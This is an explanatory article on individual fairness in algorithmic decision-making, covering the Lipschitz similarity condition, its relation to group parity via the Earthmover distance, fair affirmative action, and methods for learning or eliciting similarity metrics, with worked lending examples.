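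That left a wide gap between a loss that must grow in proportion to k and a guarantee that grew exponentially, and Dwork and colleagues asked whether anyone could improve the guarantee. Boedihardjo and colleagues closed the gap for people who fill a ball in an ordinary space of k dimensions, where the best achievable loss is proportional to k until it reaches the size of the ball. They used the exponential mechanism but restricted it to treatments designed for a set of well-spaced representatives. Their general bound for this method also covers any population of doubling dimension k, because at most (4r/s)^k representatives spaced more than s apart can lie within a distance r of any person. If s is about 6k, that number is small enough for the bound to give a loss proportional to k, so the guarantee can be improved to grow at the same rate as the lower bound.

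Each additional respect in which the metric distinguishes people therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the unavoidable loss in the worst populations. When everyone is within a distance of about k of everyone else, the method of representatives may choose just one representative, and everybody then gets the same treatment. A regulator can reduce the loss by scaling up all the distances, which lets the vendor tailor its offers more closely but also treat every pair of people more differently.

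## When similar treatment produces equal group outcomes

If two groups have the same mix of payment records, any rule that treats equal records equally will accept both at the same rate. If the mixes differ, the rates can differ too, and Dwork and colleagues worked out how large that difference can be.

Call the protected group S and the other group T. Among all the classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, find the one with the largest gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. That gap is the bias between the groups:

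bias(S, T) = the maximum, over every M that satisfies the condition, of (acceptance rate in S − acceptance rate in T).

Swapping yes and no turns a gap in favour of S into an equal gap in favour of T, so the order of the groups doesn't matter. The bias depends only on the metric and on who is in each group, so a regulator can compute it before any vendor proposes a rule. The bias also applies to decisions with many outcomes, such as sorting visitors into 66 market segments. If the segments that are more likely for S than for T count as a yes and the rest as a no, the resulting yes-or-no rule has the same gap and still satisfies the condition.

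### The Earthmover distance

The Earthmover distance is the least average distance that people in group S must move, under the metric d, to match the distribution of group T. A plan for the move specifies h(x, y), the share of S that goes from position x to position y. The shares leaving x must add up to the share of S that starts there, and the shares arriving at y must add up to the share of T found there. The average distance moved under a plan is the sum of h(x, y) × d(x, y) over all pairs of positions, and the Earthmover distance is the smallest such average among all plans. Mathematicians also call it a Wasserstein distance.

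Suppose people differ only in a credit score between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is the gap in their scores. Half of S scores 0.2 and half scores 0.6, while half of T scores 0.4 and half scores 0.8. The plan with the smallest average move shifts everyone in S up by 0.2, so the Earthmover distance is 0.2. Sending the people at 0.2 to 0.8 and the people at 0.6 to 0.4 would also match the two groups, but the average move would be 0.4.

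Dwork and colleagues proved that if d is a metric, the bias under statistical distance is at most the Earthmover distance, and the two are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart. In the example, the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points under any classifier that satisfies the condition. A bank that accepts each person with a probability equal to her score reaches that limit, accepting 40% of S and 60% of T.

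### Why the two numbers are equal

One half of the proof uses a coupling, which pairs members of one group with members of the other. It can pair each person in S who scores 0.2 with someone in T who scores 0.4, and each person at 0.6 with someone at 0.8. The condition limits the difference in chances within each pair to 0.2, so the groups' average chances can't differ by more than 0.2 either. The same reasoning works for any pairing. The worse pairing, with an average distance of 0.4, shows only that the gap is at most 0.4, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit.

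The other half of the proof is to show that some classifier reaches the limit. Finding the most biased classifier is a linear programme, and every linear programme has a dual, a second programme whose best value equals that of the first. Here the dual is to find the cheapest plan for moving the earth. Each person's chance of acceptance can be treated as the price of earth at her position. The Lipschitz condition then means that prices at two places never differ by more than the cost of hauling earth between them, so nobody can profit from hauling. Duality guarantees that, at some set of prices, the total gain in value from the cheapest plan equals its cost. In the example those prices are the scores, since each load gains 0.2 in value and costs 0.2 to move.

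Prices can be any numbers, but chances must lie between 0 and 1. Only the differences between prices matter, so we can shift them all by the same amount to make the lowest 0. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the highest price is then at most 1, and the prices are valid chances.

When some distances exceed 1, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the difference in acceptance rates. Suppose 90% of each group has identical records, and the remaining 10% of S is at a distance of 3 from the remaining 10% of T. The Earthmover distance is 0.3, but the acceptance rates can't differ by more than 10 points. A regulator can make the Earthmover distance equal the largest possible difference again by counting every distance above 1 as 1. This doesn't change which decision rules satisfy the condition, because statistical distance never exceeds 1.

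Equality can also fail if d violates the triangle inequality, because the condition then keeps some people's chances closer together than the distance d between them requires.

For the relative measure D∞, Dwork and colleagues proved the upper limit but left the exact value open. The limit can be quite loose. Under D∞, the chances of two people 0.2 apart can differ by at most about 10 points, as with 55% and 45%. The coupling in the example therefore keeps the groups within 10 points of each other, which is half the limit given by the Earthmover distance.

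### Small distances guarantee parity, and large ones only fail to guarantee it

When the Earthmover distance between two groups is small, approximate parity holds regardless of the vendor's goals. This applies to any two groups, including ones that no law protects. A metric can therefore protect people against redundant encoding. A visitor's browsing history may reveal her religion, but if believers and non-believers have nearly the same distribution under the metric, the vendor can't use that information to treat the two groups very differently on average.

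Exact parity also prevents a vendor from learning anything new about a person's group from her outcome. A small gap doesn't guarantee similar protection, although Dwork and colleagues state that it does. If 2% of one group and nobody in the other receives a particular outcome, the statistical distance between the groups' outcome distributions can be as low as 0.02, yet everyone who receives that outcome belongs to the first group.

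Similar reasoning applies to accuracy. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) connects the Lipschitz condition and the Wasserstein distance to accuracy parity, the requirement that predictions be about equally accurate in both groups. When the groups are similar, a predictor that satisfies the Lipschitz condition has some protection against large differences in accuracy between them.

A large Earthmover distance means that some classifier satisfies the condition and violates parity. Even very different groups can have both individual fairness and group fairness, since giving everyone the same chance satisfies both. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* is therefore mistaken in concluding that they cannot. A rule that favours higher scores can also satisfy both. In the example, a bank could give a 40% chance of acceptance to everyone who scores 0.2 or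 0.4 and a 60% chance to everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8. It would accept half of each group, and no two people's chances would differ by more than their scores.

### Two clusters of borrowers

Similar treatment and equal group outcomes are harder to reconcile for some groups. In a case adapted from Dwork and colleagues, a population of 1,000 people includes 100 members of the protected group S. The metric divides everyone into two clusters by credit record, with a distance of 0 between people in the same cluster and 1 between people in different ones. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of S and 90 other people. The high-credit cluster contains 10 members of S and 810 others.

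A bank has an ordinary loan and a better one, and it offers the better loan only to the high-credit cluster, which contains 10% of S and 90% of everyone else. The similar-treatment condition allows this because people in the same cluster get the same offer, and people in different clusters can have completely different chances. The Earthmover distance between S and everyone else is 0.8, because 80% of S would have to change clusters to match the others. No rule that satisfies the condition can therefore produce a wider gap.

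Suppose a regulator also demands parity. If people in the low-credit cluster have a chance p of the better loan and those in the high-credit cluster have a chance q, the rate is 0.9p + 0.1q in S and 0.1p + 0.9q among the others. These rates are equal only if p = q, so the bank must give all 1,000 people the same chance, regardless of credit record.

Which loan people get then depends on the bank's finances. Suppose each better loan earns the bank 1 more than the ordinary loan when the borrower has high credit, and loses it 2 when the borrower has low credit. Offering the better loan to everyone earns 820 − 360 = 460, so the bank does that. If each low-credit borrower cost it 5 instead, the same offer would lose 80, and the bank would offer the better loan to nobody. Parity would still hold, but no member of S would have gained anything.

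Without a parity requirement, a bank that wants to be rid of S can show everyone in the low-credit cluster a hostile message, designed to drive customers away, in place of the ordinary offer. Because they all see the same message, the condition still holds. The bank loses 90% of its business with S but only 10% of its business with the others. Dwork and colleagues say their definition prevents a business from cutting off a segment in which a protected group is over-represented, but it does so only if the metric places people in that segment close to people outside it.

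### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action" for groups this far apart. It requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes that condition between members of S and members of T.

The data owner begins by mapping S onto T. Each member of S gets a lottery over possible counterparts in T. Across S, every person in T must come up equally often, and similar members of S must have similar lotteries. Of the mappings that meet both requirements, the data owner chooses the one with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts.

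In the two-cluster case, 90% of T has high credit, so 90% of the counterparts must have high credit too. The 10 high-credit members of S can have counterparts in their own cluster. The 90 low-credit members are identical under the metric, so they must share one lottery, which gives each a high-credit counterpart with probability 8/9 and a low-credit one with probability 1/9. The average distance between a member of S and the counterpart is 0.8.

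The next step is to reweight the vendor's loss. The loss from giving person y in T the outcome a becomes

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + the sum, over every x in S, of μₓ(y) × L(x, a),

where μₓ(y) is the probability that y is x's counterpart. Each person in T now carries a share of the gains and losses from the members of S she stands in for, and the total over T equals the vendor's original total over all 1,000 people. With a loss of 2 for each low-credit borrower, offering the better loan to a high-credit person in T is now worth about 0.81 to the bank instead of 1.

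Finally, the data owner solves the linear programme for T alone, using the new loss, and treats each member of S as it would treat a counterpart drawn from her lottery. In this case the bank still gains from offering the better loan to high-credit people in T, so they all get it and low-credit people in T don't. The chances of getting the better loan compare as follows, in per cent.

| Rule | Low credit, in S (90 people) | High credit, in S (10) | Low credit, others (90) | High credit, others (810) | Bank's gain |
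|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 820 |
| Condition and parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 460 |
| Fair affirmative action | 89 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 660 |

Fair affirmative action offers the better loan to 90% of each group, and it costs the bank less than half as much as combining parity with the full condition.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the method satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people within S and every pair within T. It also keeps the groups' rates within a tolerance ε of each other, which the data owner sets when mapping S onto T. With a tolerance of 10 points, the low-credit members of S would have a 78% chance of the better loan, and the rate for S as a whole would be 80%.

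The method does not guarantee similar treatment for any particular pair of people from different groups. A low-credit member of S has an 89% chance of the better loan, and someone in T with the same credit record has none. The method does limit the average violation. For each member of S, take the person in T for whom the difference in treatment most exceeds the distance between them. The average of these excesses over S is at most the average distance between members of S and their counterparts in the mapping. This is because every counterpart satisfies the condition with everyone in T, so the excess for a member of S is at most her distance from her counterpart. In the two-cluster case, the excess is 8/9 for 90 members of S and 0 for the other 10, which averages exactly 0.8. This guarantee is weak for the low-credit people in T, who bear all of the violation.

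The mapping prevents one serious abuse. If a regulator dropped the condition between groups and demanded parity instead, the bank could offer the better loan to the 90 low-credit members of S and refuse the 10 with good credit. It would still offer that loan to 90% of each group and meet the condition within each. A bank trying to prove that S is a bad risk would choose this policy. Fair affirmative action gives the 10 high-credit members of S the same chances as high-credit people in T.

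The reweighting is optional. If each low-credit borrower cost the bank 11, the bank would withdraw the better loan from everyone under the reweighted loss. Without the reweighting, it would ignore S when choosing its policy for T, everyone would keep the chances in the last row of the table, and the bank would lose 60. Dwork and colleagues think the version without reweighting suits a vendor that knows too little about S to have an opinion, or one whose past discrimination against S has given it a special legal status.

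In a 2016 interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork compared the method to a Texas policy that guarantees the top students of every high school a place at any state university. She also mentioned a proposal by John Roemer, a Yale scholar of distributive justice, to group students by their mothers' education and admit those in each group who spend the most hours on homework. Roemer argues that a student from a background with little education may never have seen anyone study for long hours and may not realise this is possible.

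The comparison is only approximate, because the method doesn't match people strictly by rank. In the score example, ranking would pair the members of S at 0.2 with people in T at 0.4, and those at 0.6 with people at 0.8. But the two halves of S are only 0.4 apart, so the lotteries that assign them counterparts in T may differ by at most 0.4. The best permitted mapping gives each person a counterpart of the same rank with probability 0.7 and of the other rank with probability 0.3. If the bank accepts people in T with chances of 0.4 and 0.8, the chances in S are 0.52 and 0.68. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 60%, but the stronger half of S is accepted less often than the stronger half of T. Strict ranking would have given S chances of 0.4 and 0.8, which also satisfy the condition within S. The method therefore reduces differences within the protected group more than its own fairness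 rule requires.

### Adjusting the metric

Another option is to keep the Lipschitz condition for everyone and change the metric. Dwork and colleagues propose finding a metric that stays as close as possible to the old one while making the Earthmover distance between S and T small. The argument for changing the metric is that the old one may miss potential that people had no chance to develop. One of the strongest members of S may then resemble one of the strongest members of T more than she resembles someone in T with the same score. The change would mainly affect distances between the groups, leaving those within each group the same except perhaps for their scale.

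Some college admissions offices already do something like this when they add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. In the score example, adding 0.2 to every score in S makes the two groups identical, so every classifier that satisfies the condition also satisfies parity. Fair affirmative action openly treats some people in S and T less alike than the metric requires, whereas adjusting the metric avoids that violation. For this reason, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* cites the idea of adjusting the metric in arguing that the two kinds of fairness need not conflict.

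Adding points works well when one group's scores are a shifted copy of the other's, but the two clusters don't fit that pattern. Adding enough points to move the 90 low-credit members of S into the high-credit cluster would put all of S there, compared with 90% of the others. It would also erase the difference between those 90 and the 10 who already had good credit.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, developed a practical version. They rank people within each group, then link people in the same quantile across groups, such as the top tenth of women and the top tenth of men. A learning method then transforms the data so that linked people end up close together and people who were already close stay close. They report a large degree of both individual and group fairness in tests that included the COMPAS records.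 The method depends on the assumption that equal ranks in different groups mean equal merit, which the data can't confirm.

Fair affirmative action and added points both move S towards the distribution of T. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, object to making the privileged group the standard. They move every group's scores towards a middle distribution, the one with the smallest average squared distance from the groups' own distributions, and use a number θ between 0 and 1 to set how far the scores move. If S and T are equally large in the score example, the middle distribution has half its scores at 0.3 and half at 0.7. Moving the scores all the way there raises every score in S by 0.1 and lowers every score in T by 0.1. This keeps the new scores closer to the originals, with an average squared change of 0.01 compared with 0.02 if only S moves. But it lowers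 T's scores, which added points would not do. Zehlike and colleagues also warn that a disadvantaged group that does unexpectedly well at some task would lose part of its lead.

Xu and Strohmer (2024) proved in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that, under mild assumptions, reaching parity with the smallest change to the scores violates the Lipschitz condition on the original scores, even if the permitted difference is a thousand times the distance. In the example, two people who both scored 0.5, one from S and one from T, would end up at 0.6 and 0.4. The distance between them was zero, so the condition permits no difference, whatever the multiple. Going only part of the way towards parity makes this gap smaller but doesn't close it.

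Their theorem concerns the most accurate rule that achieves a given degree of parity. They exclude less accurate rules because a constant prediction would meet every requirement and be useless. But some rules fall between the most accurate one and a constant prediction. For example, a rule that assigns 0.4 to the two lower scores and 0.6 to the two higher ones satisfies both parity and the condition, with an average squared change of 0.02, twice the minimum.

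Xu and Strohmer attribute the disagreement to two kinds of similarity. Reaching parity with the least change to predictions means treating people alike if they have the same position within their own groups, while individual fairness depends on their positions in the whole population. They also found that a weaker form of individual fairness allows a compromise. If people whose scores are less than 0.05 apart must get predictions less than 0.15 apart, the predictions in the example can move halfway to parity. Shifting each group's predictions by 0.05 toward the other's reduces the difference between the groups' averages from 0.2 to 0.1.

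*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a similar pattern in a test on Adult, a real dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A method that pushed the groups towards parity reduced individual fairness more when the groups' attributes were farther apart in Wasserstein distance. The method was also more likely to reduce individual fairness when the groups had different averages than when they differed mainly in spread.

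### When protected groups overlap

All of these methods compare groups that have no members in common. A Black woman belongs to two protected groups, and mapping women onto men would match her with different people than mapping Black people onto everyone else would. Dwork and colleagues thought their method could handle several separate groups but left overlapping ones as an open problem.

The classifier that accepted only Black men and white women showed that parity for each attribute doesn't guarantee parity for every combination. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) found that, under weak conditions, parity for every combination implies parity for each attribute. One solution is therefore to treat each combination as a separate group, as Zehlike and colleagues do. They can then move especially disadvantaged combinations further towards parity than the rest. But ten yes-or-no traits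 produce up to 1,024 groups, and the researchers acknowledge that their method works poorly for small groups.

Dividing people up this way creates another problem for fair affirmative action. The method guarantees similar treatment only within each group, so it would not guarantee that a Black woman is treated like a similar white woman or Black man. The guarantee covers about half of all pairs of people when there are two equally large groups, about a quarter when there are four, and about one in a thousand when there are 1,024.

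Later researchers have made more progress on parity than on that guarantee. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2023) corrects the scores for one attribute after another, using a middle distribution each time, and *EquiPy* (2025) provides software for this approach. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) relaxes parity by keeping the predictions for every pair of groups within a chosen Wasserstein distance of each other, but it still assigns each person to a single group.

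Measurement is also difficult. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) studied online comments that may mention several religions, and compared false positive rates across every combination. It gave small subgroups less weight, as Kearns and colleagues did. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) avoids the overlap by assuming that each person belongs to exactly one group, while acknowledging that this is false.

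## Where the measure of similarity comes from

Someone must specify the distance between each pair of people before any of these calculations can begin. A bank with 1,000 applicants would need 499,500 distances, and no bank or regulator keeps such a list. Dwork and colleagues called this distance metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum still found little progress on it in 2019.

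### The proposals of 2012

Ideally, the metric would reflect who is truly alike for the task. Where nobody knows this, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation society can agree on. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they wanted the metric to be public and open to continual revision. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

They also pointed out that many institutions already use a metric without publishing it. Credit scores measure how similar borrowers are, and a college's formula for combining grades with test scores does the same for applicants. These are convenient starting points, but a credit score ranks people on a single scale of quality. A 20-year-old who has never borrowed and a 50-year-old who has missed payments could have the same score, and the distance between them would then be zero.

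Another candidate was AALIM, an IBM project that used heart scans, recordings and doctors' reports to help cardiologists find earlier patients similar to a current one. It did not yet supply distances. Fleisher doubts that a system built for diagnosis would contain the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs. A metric for college admissions might have to place a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 close to a black applicant with 1250, because black students typically have less access to test preparation. Deciding whether it should do so requires a judgement about fairness, which a tool for finding similar cases would not provide.

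If a correct metric exists but nobody has written it down, a regulator could ask a panel of experts for the distances between selected pairs and estimate the rest. Because experts are expensive, Dwork and colleagues asked how few questions would be enough to estimate every distance to within a factor C. If C is 2, a true distance of 0.1 could be estimated as anything from 0.05 to 0.2. They left the question open, but suggested that the problem would be easier if the estimates for some fraction of the pairs could be wrong by any amount. That would weaken the rule's main appeal, which is that it protects every pair.

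"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests that machine learning would help measure distances between people in the same group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. One method is to build a metric for the majority first, then give each minority member the position of the majority member she most resembles. In the earlier hiring example, someone who knew both groups would place the minority's talented engineers beside the majority's talented finance graduates. Like fair affirmative action, this method uses the majority as the standard.

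The last proposal was to let users choose the metric. A website could offer several, each protecting certain attributes, and a user who didn't want her religion to count would pick one that ignored it. Dwork and colleagues weren't sure that different metrics for different users made sense, since they assumed a single metric in all their results. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, adds that many people would have no preference between the metrics. Others might choose badly. For example, a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations could choose a metric that doesn't account for racial bias. An algorithm that discriminated against her would then pass the test, though it would be strange to call it fair because of her optimism.

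### Asking a human arbiter

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) sets out what to ask an expert and how often. The expert, called an arbiter, is a fair-minded person with no explicit biases who knows the field well enough to recognise who is similar to whom. The arbiter doesn't have to explain these judgements. The basic version assumes one arbiter, or several who always agree, and answers that are consistent and don't change over time.

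She judges whether person a is closer to b or to c, and she rates the distance between two people as a number from 0 to 1. Few people are used to producing consistent numbers like these, so the method relies on the comparisons and uses as few numbers as possible.

It also exploits an asymmetry in the Lipschitz condition. If the estimated distances are too small, the bank has to treat people more alike than necessary, but it still satisfies the condition under the true metric. Only overestimates let unfair treatment through. Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, which never exceeds the true distance by more than a small error α. The simplest one uses a single reference person r and estimates the distance between x and y as

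|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, the difference between d(x, r) and d(y, r) can't be larger than d(x, y). If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart.

The arbiter's comparisons are enough to sort everybody by distance from r. She then gives the numerical distance from r for the first and last person in the line. If the two numbers differ by more than α, the program cuts the line in half, and she gives the distances for the ends of each half. The halving continues until the ends of a stretch are within α of each other, and everyone in that stretch gets the same number. With 1,000 people and α at 0.1, sorting takes about 9,000 comparisons, and the arbiter supplies at most 150 numbers. At a minute per comparison, the sorting alone would take 150 hours.

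One reference person isn't enough. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from r could be identical or as much as 0.8 apart, and their estimated distance is zero either way. Adding more reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair recovers more of the true distances without overstating any. Ilvento proved that references chosen at random will work if enough people have plenty of close neighbours, but the number required can be large. If each person in the well-covered part of the population has 4% of the whole population close by, the formula gives about 155 references for a 95% chance of success. For 1,000 people, that means about 1.4 million comparisons, almost three times the number of pairs. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests skipping candidates who are very close to a reference already chosen.

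To cover people the arbiter has never seen, the method also assumes that a program can learn from her answers to predict whether a new person is within a set distance of each reference. Several of these predictions, at different distances, give the person's approximate position. If arbiters agree with one another but no program can learn to imitate them, Ilvento takes this as a sign that the decision may need human oversight, and writes that replacing human judgement "should be viewed as a privilege and not a right".

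Real arbiters are less precise, so a second version lets them call a comparison too close to decide and make limited numerical errors. It needs fewer numbers but gives less accurate distances. When two arbiters differ slightly, the program can keep the smaller of their distances, so that a rule that satisfies the combined distances also satisfies each arbiter's. When they differ a lot, Ilvento wants them to discuss the case, and would be worried by a panel that never disagreed. Keeping a separate metric for each arbiter makes it easy to replace one later. Ilvento leaves open who should appoint the arbiters and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. The work is theoretical and involved no actual arbiters.

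### Learning from comparable examples

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, asked people for less. Their methods start from examples that ought to get the same treatment, and they assume that each example already has a description φ(x), a list of numbers. The learned metric has the form

d(x, y) = (φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ Σ (φ(x) − φ(y)),

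where the matrix Σ sets how much each kind of difference counts. Learning the metric means finding Σ.

The first method, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples. Members of a group should differ only in ways that don't matter, so FACE finds the directions in which they vary most and removes those directions from the metric. Suppose two applicants differ by 3 in a direction that mostly reflects sex and by 1 in a direction that reflects skill. If d is the sum of the squared differences, it is 9 + 1 = 10 before FACE removes the first direction and 1 afterward.

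The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a person will call a pair at distance d comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), which is 100% at a distance of 0, 54% at 1 and 9% at 3. It then searches for the Σ that makes the actual labels most likely. FACE makes better use of large, clean groups, but it may also discard relevant differences between members of a group. EXPLORE handles inconsistent labels better.

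One early test used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text. In ordinary embeddings, names common among European Americans lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do. Mukherjee and colleagues checked seven such unwanted associations, concerning race, sex and age, using 1,200 popular New York baby names as their comparable examples. EXPLORE and the strongest version of FACE each made five of the seven associations statistically insignificant, whereas two earlier correction methods did so for none. Useful associations remained, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, but so did the link between male terms and mathematics, under every method.

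The other test used Adult, the income dataset of 48,842 people. The researchers combined EXPLORE with SenSR, a training method that keeps predictions steady when a person's data change in ways the metric treats as irrelevant. They compared the combination with an ordinary classifier, with SenSR using an earlier metric, and with adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that predicts the protected trait.

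| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction after changing marital status | Same prediction after changing sex or race | Largest gap between the sexes' true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.216 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.110 |
| SenSR, earlier metric | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.087 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 0.084 |

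The learned metric did slightly better than the earlier one on every measure, and both reduced accuracy by three or four points. The definition of comparable is more troubling, because it relied on income instead of human judgment. The researchers labelled a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and not comparable otherwise. If underpayment kept a woman below $50,000, she would therefore count as not comparable to an equally qualified man whose proper salary was above it. A metric learned from such labels can remove the effect of sex within an income bracket, but it can't correct for the effect of sex on which bracket a person falls into.

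### Yes-or-no judgements about pairs

Lahoti and colleagues doubted that people could put a number on how similar two individuals are, but thought it much easier to say whether two people are equally deserving. An experienced recruiter may know that a machine learning researcher with many citations is about as strong as a programming languages researcher with fewer, because citation rates differ between the two fields. Writing a formula for that would be hard, but the recruiter can link the two people as equally deserving. Fleisher goes further and argues that for some tasks no number for similarity exists, because the values involved share no common scale.

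These links form what they call a fairness graph. An expert can link people one pair at a time or sort them into classes of equal merit, and when two groups are too different to compare directly, the method falls back on ranks within each group. The graph may cover only a small sample of the people in the training data. The program then gives each person i a new position zᵢ, chosen to minimise

(1 − γ) Σ Wˣᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ Wᶠᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

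The weight Wˣᵢⱼ is high when two people's data are similar apart from the protected attributes, and Wᶠᵢⱼ is 1 if the two people are linked and 0 otherwise. Raising γ gives the human judgements more influence over the result. Another constraint stops the program from giving everyone the same position. The output is a formula that converts any new applicant's data into a position without further human judgements, and any standard classifier can use the positions. The links bring people's positions closer together but do not limit how differently the classifier can treat them, so they protect people less than the Lipschitz condition does.

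In one experiment the researchers invented 1,000 applicants to US graduate schools, 600 for training and 400 for testing. Coaching and repeated attempts had inflated one group's supplementary scores, so its members needed a total of at least 1 to succeed, while members of the other group needed only 0. The fairness graph used 5,538 of the 360,000 possible comparisons. The researchers compared their method with using the original data without the protected attribute, two earlier ways of transforming data for fairness, and the correction for equalised odds by Hardt and colleagues. They gave all of these the fairness judgements as extra data. The new method treated linked people most consistently and balanced the groups' error rates about as well as the correction designed for that purpose. It was also the most accurate, because the links contained information about how the same score meant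 different things in the two groups. In a version with 203 features, one of the other methods appeared more consistent, but only because it accepted virtually everyone.

The similarity judgements in this experiment came from a program. It scored each group with a separate model and linked people who fell in the same quantile, so its judgements already corrected for the inflated scores. The 2019 result shows that the method makes good use of sound judgements, but not whether people supply them. Lahoti and colleagues did collect human judgements for two real datasets, one of 8,803 COMPAS records and the other of 1,993 US communities.

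### From a few known pairs to everyone

In a network with a million members, people can judge only a small fraction of the pairs, even if each judgement is just a yes or no. Some researchers use a limited number of questions about the metric to look for a fair rule directly, instead of estimating the whole metric. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few pairs whose similarity is known and uses a program to estimate the similarity of others. It is designed for graphs, such as the network of users and items behind a recommendation service. Earlier fairness methods for graphs assumed that somebody had already measured the similarity of every pair.

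FairExpand alternates between two steps. It first trains a model to classify the members of the network, adding a penalty whenever the model gives different representations to a pair known to be similar. Another program then uses the resulting representations to predict which other pairs are similar. FairExpand adds the most likely pairs to the list of known ones and starts the training again.

In the second step, the program can't treat pairs missing from the list as examples of dissimilar people, because a missing pair may be one that nobody checked. The program also tends to add links only among members who already have some, which leaves the rest of the network without protection, so the researchers have it add a share of the new links at random. If a round adds 100 links and the random share is 20%, the program adds the 80 links it ranks highest and 20 chosen at random.

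Salganik and colleagues report that, in tests on six real networks, similar members got more similar representations and the model still classified accurately. But the guessed links are less reliable than the original ones. A random link may connect two people who have nothing relevant in common, which reduces accuracy. Missing links are worse for fairness. If the original pairs include nobody from some minority, the program has little information for finding that minority's counterparts and may never link its members to anyone.

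### How close counts as similar

Many of these methods need a cutoff beyond which two people no longer count as similar. Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of her neighbours' predictions, so they have to choose a distance τ within which people count as neighbours. Their measure, which they call local predictive consistency, is linked to the Lipschitz condition. If the predictions for any two people within τ of each other differ by no more than the distance between them, then each person's prediction is within τ of her neighbours' average. So if τ is 0.2 and a person's prediction is 0.3 from that average, she and at least one of her neighbours violate the condition.

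If τ is too large, the average includes people who aren't comparable. If it is too small, some people have no neighbours, so the method compares them only with themselves and gives them a perfect score. People with unusual histories are more likely to have no neighbours, so a careless auditor could report excellent fairness for the people for whom the data are least informative. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many people have neighbours and giving separate results for them.

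The score also depends on who else is in the data. An applicant might look fairly treated when compared with March applicants but unfairly treated when compared with April applicants, even though her prediction hasn't changed. A lender can avoid this by comparing every applicant with one fixed reference population. The distances in Zhao and Ng's experiments come from rescaled and simplified applicant data, so the method doesn't settle which differences ought to count.

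Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found that the choice of tolerance can decide which of two models appears fairer. They studied systems that make several predictions from one internal representation, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. Auditors check whether gaps between predictions exceed a tolerance δ, which they often derive from distances between the model's own internal representations. A model that spreads its representations farther apart therefore gets a looser tolerance and a better score, even if its predictions are no more consistent.

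Suppose model A's predictions for similar cases typically differ by 0.25 and model B's by 0.30. If A's internal distances imply a tolerance of 0.10 and B's imply 0.25, A exceeds its tolerance by 0.15 and B by 0.05, so B looks fairer. With a tolerance of 0.10 for both, the excesses are 0.15 and 0.20, so A looks fairer. Ding and colleagues proved that the ranking stays the same if the gap between the models under a common tolerance is larger than the total shift in the tolerances. Here the gap is 0.05 and the shift is 0.15, so the ranking can reverse.

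They propose choosing δ once for each dataset, from a reference model, and using it for every system. They also developed a training method that greatly reduced violations on an image benchmark. On medical data, simpler methods sometimes had fewer violations than theirs under the common δ. Their audit compares predictions across different tasks, which is quite different from comparing two loan applicants, but any audit that takes its cutoff from the model under test has the same weakness. A common δ makes the comparison between models valid, but someone still has to justify its value.

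### Judges who share a bias

Most of these methods rely at some point on human judgement. Fleisher grants that this is promising, since people can often recognise unfairness that they couldn't define, and moral philosophers use intuitions about cases in much the same way. But people also have biases they are unaware of. A common response is to average the answers of many judges, which reduces independent errors but doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

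Suppose the true distance between two loan applicants is 0.05. Each judge's estimate has a random error of about 0.2, and every judge also adds 0.15 because one applicant has a foreign name. Averaging 100 judges' estimates reduces the random error to about 0.02, but the average is still near 0.20, so the bank may give the two applicants chances of a loan that differ by 20 percentage points. The large panel also makes the wrong estimate look precise. The error is an overestimate, which Ilvento's method has to avoid, and no consistency check on the judges' estimates would reveal it.

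Some philosophers and psychologists suspect that what looks like unconscious bias is often conscious bias that people won't admit to. Fleisher replies that hidden conscious bias distorts a similarity metric just as much as unconscious bias does.

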